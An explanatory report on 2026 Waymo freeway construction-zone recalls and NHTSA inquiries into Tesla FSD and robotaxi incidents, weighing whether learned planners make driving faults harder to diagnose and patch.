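The freeway fault first appeared in Phoenix in April 2026, five months after public freeway rides began. On 11 April one Waymo drove past signs marking a ramp as closed and into a construction zone, and on 19 April five more did the same. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had changed how it handled closures. On 18 May, seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane and entered freeway lanes where construction was under way. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, and in June it recalled 3,871 vehicles.

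In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), as amended on 2 July, Waymo says the car could enter a construction zone at speed because it gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the zone. The first is a planning error and the second is a perception error. Because of the "and/or", it is unclear how many of the 13 incidents came from each.

As a remedy, Waymo improved the software's recognition of construction zones, gave them more weight relative to other hazards, and made the car slow down when it detected that it might be in one. It also changed its operations so that staff could better identify planned closures and remote assistants could do more to help a car that had entered one. Waymo began installing the updated software on 16 June, began returning to freeways on 25 June, and had updated every driverless car by 29 June. An earlier version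 of the filing, dated 17 June, described the remedy only in general terms.

Eight more closed-lane incidents occurred between 1 October and 6 November, according to Rivers. On 6 November Waymo updated its software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the new filing, quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Three days later, three Waymos entered coned-off lanes on Highway 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another Waymo tried to pass California Highway Patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and briefly drove onto the shoulder.

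California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November. Its spokesman said Waymo's "recurring incursions" into active construction zones were an imminent hazard and came after earlier restrictions and corrective actions, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). Waymo replied that there had been no injuries or collisions, and it paused freeway driving in its other markets too, according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). To return, the company must show the DMV that its cars can detect and respond safely to construction zones, emergency vehicles and similar situations. Meanwhile, it plans to keep testing on highways with a trained specialist in the car.

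On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls. One covers closed freeway lanes, and the only remedy for now is to keep the cars off freeways. The other covers intersections where a police officer or other emergency worker directs traffic by hand. That recall followed a collision in which a Waymo obeyed an officer's directions until something blocked its view of the officer. Waymo finished updating its cars to address this fault on 6 November.

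Press reports give different sizes for the November recalls. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a report that they cover 3,871 vehicles, but that is the number in the June filing. Rivers gives 4,488 for each recall, which appears to be the whole driverless fleet, including cars with Waymo's newer sixth-generation system.

| Recall | Vehicles | Incidents Waymo reported | Remedy |
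|---|---|---|---|
| School buses, December 2025 | 3,067 | 12 citations | Software update in November 2025, now under federal inquiry |
| Freeway construction zones, June 2026 | 3,871 | At least 13 | Software and operational changes in June |
| Closed freeway lanes, November 2026 | 4,488 | 11 | None yet; cars stay off freeways |
| Traffic directed by hand, November 2026 | 4,488 | One collision | Software update, complete by 6 November |

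The vehicle counts in the recalls include every car that had the software, whether or not it made an error on the road. Waymo listed the share of cars with the defect as 100 per cent in both the school-bus and the June filings because every car runs the same program.

Because the cars share software, their incidents also come in clusters. Of the 24 freeway incidents in the table, 15 happened on three days, when five, seven and three cars made what appears to be the same mistake. A badly marked lane closure might confuse one human driver in a thousand, but if it confuses one Waymo, it will probably confuse the next. The usual mileage calculation treats failures as independent, so it can make a fleet look more predictable than it is. But shared software also means that a repair can reach the whole fleet within two weeks.

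### Is learned behaviour hard to patch?

The learned planner may be why the problem recurred. A neural network has no line of code about cones that engineers can correct, and a retrained one may handle closures like those in its training data but fail at one that looks different. The freeway record is consistent with this explanation, since the cars made mistakes again after a remedy aimed at the same kind of place.

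It fits other explanations equally well. A hand-coded planner would also drive into a closed lane if the software didn't recognise that it was closed. The information Waymo's operations staff supplied to the cars may also have omitted planned closures, which would be a problem with the company's procedures. Or freeway driving may have increased. Waymo recorded at least 13 incidents in 38 days of spring and 11 in 40 days of autumn, but it had 16 per cent more driverless cars by autumn and had restricted freeway driving for part of the spring. Without knowing how many freeway miles the cars drove or, better, how many closed lanes they came across, nobody outside Waymo can tell whether the June remedy reduced the risk.

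Hand-coded planners also make the planning error in the June filing. If the planner penalizes driving between two cones less than passing close to a stopped truck, the car will drive between the cones. If an engineer raises the penalty for the cones, the car may refuse to cross a line of them that a construction crew has set out to guide traffic into another lane. Unlike a learned planner, though, a hand-coded one has these two penalties, which the engineer can read.

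A smaller recall from May 2026 points more clearly to a fault in the decision itself. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (NHTSA, 2026) says that on faster roads the car "may slow but not stop" after detecting a flooded lane that it might not be able to get through. The car had detected the water, so perception had worked at least in part. But the planner may have received an estimate that the water was probably shallow, in which case slowing down was a reasonable response to poor information.

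Waymo seems able to change its cars' behaviour quickly. It sent out the school-bus fix within a week of deciding on it and the freeway remedy within a month of the May incidents. It was harder to establish that each change worked in situations the engineers hadn't seen. A learned planner adds to that difficulty because nobody can trace which situations a change affects, and in this sense the recalls count against learned planning. But Waymo hasn't said whether it retrained the network or added rules around it. If it added rules, the recurrence would be evidence about hand-written patches.

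Waymo could settle much of this with data it already has. It could replay its sensor data from the May closures through the October software. If the software still entered the closed lanes, the June remedy never worked. If it stayed out, the October incidents involved a new problem, and logs of what the software had detected would show whether perception had found the cones. The validation layer's decision on each path would be just as useful. The DMV may get some of this evidence before it lets Waymo back on the freeways, but the company doesn't have to publish it.

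### Federal inquiries into supervised Teslas

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is harder to judge, because a person is supposed to correct the software's mistakes before they become crashes. On 7 October 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry into traffic violations by cars using FSD, covering about 2.88 million vehicles. The opening document, *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), lists 58 incidents, with 14 crashes, 23 injuries and no deaths. Complaints accounted for 44 of the incidents and the rest came from crash reports and the media, so the total depends on who noticed and reported a violation, and it can't be turned into a rate.

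Many of the reports are about red lights. In six crashes, a Tesla with FSD on ran a red light and collided with other vehicles, and four of these crashes injured people. In at least some incidents, the car stopped completely, then set off while the light was still red. Several incidents happened at one intersection in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla has since taken action. In other reports, cars turned into oncoming lanes, crossed double yellow lines, or went straight from a turn-only lane.

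A car that stops at a red light and then drives on while it is still red may have misread the signal, perhaps by responding to an arrow meant for another lane. It may also have read the signal correctly and moved for another reason. For example, a network trained on human driving might have learned to go when the cars beside it go. Repeated failures at one intersection suggest that something about its layout contributed to the error, but they fit both explanations.

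NHTSA has asked Tesla for the evidence needed to distinguish perception errors from bad decisions. In *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), a letter dated 3 December, it asks for a timeline of every crash, starting 30 seconds before the first violation. Tesla must state how the system classified the traffic signals, signs and lane markings, whether the classification was right, whether it disagreed with the map, and what movement the car was planning. If the system classified a red light as green, perception was probably at fault, but if it classified the light as red and still planned a path through the junction, the decision was at fault.

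This reasoning is less reliable for a single-network system like Tesla's because, as with Waymo's EMMA, the path it plans can be inconsistent with its description of the scene. A log with the correct colour would show only that the information was available to the network.

By the time of the letter, NHTSA had 62 complaints, and the inquiry was still a preliminary evaluation, the first stage of a federal defect investigation. The agency's main concern is whether the driver had a fair chance to step in. Under the rules for driver assistance, the driver is responsible for obeying traffic law, but some reports describe a car moving into an oncoming lane with so little notice that even an attentive driver might not have time to react.

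A second NHTSA inquiry has gone further. The agency opened it in October 2024 after four crashes in conditions such as glare, and on 18 March 2026 upgraded it to an engineering analysis, the stage before it can ask for a recall. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. FSD is supposed to detect when its cameras can't see properly and warn the driver, but in the crashes NHTSA reviewed, it gave a warning only immediately before impact or not at all. In further crashes from Tesla's answers to the agency, NHTSA found that FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

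Tesla started work on a better detection system on 28 June 2024, seven months after the fatal crash and one day after reporting it to NHTSA. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. Tesla also said that limits in its data had kept it from identifying crashes consistently, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting.

These crashes provide little evidence about learned planning. They seem to have happened because the cameras lacked a clear view and the warning system failed to detect that. A hand-coded planner with the same cameras would also have driven into a car it had not detected. The crashes are more relevant to Tesla's decision in 2021 to stop using radar.

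More recent deaths are even harder to attribute. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found three more fatal crashes in federal records in November 2026. Autopilot is Tesla's older and simpler driver-assistance system, so if a record doesn't distinguish it from FSD, we can't tell which software was driving.

### Tesla's safety statistics

Tesla has told investors and customers that a car using FSD is up to ten times safer than one driven by a person, and Musk has presented a chart with the claim "85% less crashes". In their letter, which draws on a May 2026 Reuters investigation, Markey and Blumenthal object to how Tesla arrived at such figures.

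They object first that Tesla compared airbag-deployment crashes in its own cars with national data on tow-away crashes, which are much more common. Tesla also compared its cars with the whole US fleet, which is much older and has fewer modern safety features. It counted a crash as involving FSD only if the system was on within five seconds of the impact, while NHTSA's reporting order uses 30 seconds. If FSD steered into the wrong lane and the driver took over six seconds before the crash, Tesla would not count it as an FSD crash. Finally, Tesla gets its data over the car's wireless connection, which a severe crash can destroy.

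An invented example shows how such choices could add up. Two groups of cars drive equally safely, and each has 10 airbag crashes and 25 tow-away crashes over the same distance. Comparing the first group's airbag crashes with the second group's tow-away crashes gives 10 against 25, so the first group appears to have 60 per cent fewer crashes. If newer safety equipment also prevents three of the first group's airbag crashes and the short time window hides another, the comparison becomes 6 against 25, or 76 per cent fewer, without any contribution from the software.

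The size of each effect is unknown, and FSD could still be safer than unaided driving. But Tesla could easily answer the senators' first objection, because federal data include a separate category for airbag crashes. Waymo's 2025 comparison avoided that mismatch by using the same crash outcomes for its cars and human drivers.

Tesla's statistic measures the driver and the computer together, since the driver of a supervised Tesla may be the one who avoids a crash. Even a perfect version of the statistic wouldn't show how safely the planner drives alone. Waymo's crash rates measure driving without a person at the wheel, though its remote staff can still assist a car.

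Former Tesla employees who labelled video for training told Reuters that they had watched cars hit a concrete wall, fail to avoid a construction zone and nearly strike children. Tesla's software picks out unusual moments for training, so these workers probably saw far more failures than a typical owner would. Their accounts are evidence that such failures occur, but they don't establish how often.

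NHTSA says its crash reports are meant to give early warning of defects, not to compare companies. The senators want the agency to also collect mileage, road type, driving conditions and incidents without a crash, such as illegally passing a school bus. This data would help in evaluating Waymo as much as Tesla.

### Tesla's driverless cars

By early September 2026 Tesla's robotaxis had driven only about a million miles without an employee inside, too few for a useful comparison of crash rates. Tesla's earlier robotaxi rides count as supervised driving because an employee in the car could intervene.

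The one federal case specific to the robotaxis is a petition that NHTSA received on 23 September, alleging that they exceed the speed limit in active school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), the notice that opened the case on 9 October, gives the fleet size as about 1,000 vehicles. The petitioner supplied three video links, and there were no reported crashes. Opening the case means only that the agency will decide whether to investigate the allegation.

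If the allegation is true, the planner is one of several possible causes. Human drivers often speed in school zones, and a network that imitates them could learn to do the same. But a school-zone limit usually applies only at certain hours or while a light is flashing, so the software could also have misread the sign or used an outdated map. A checker with a fixed rule for speed would fail in the same way if it received the wrong limit.

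According to the senators' letter, Tesla is the only company that regularly redacts the details of its crash reports to NHTSA as confidential business information. The public can therefore learn that a Tesla crashed while the software was on, but often can't learn what maneuver the software had planned.
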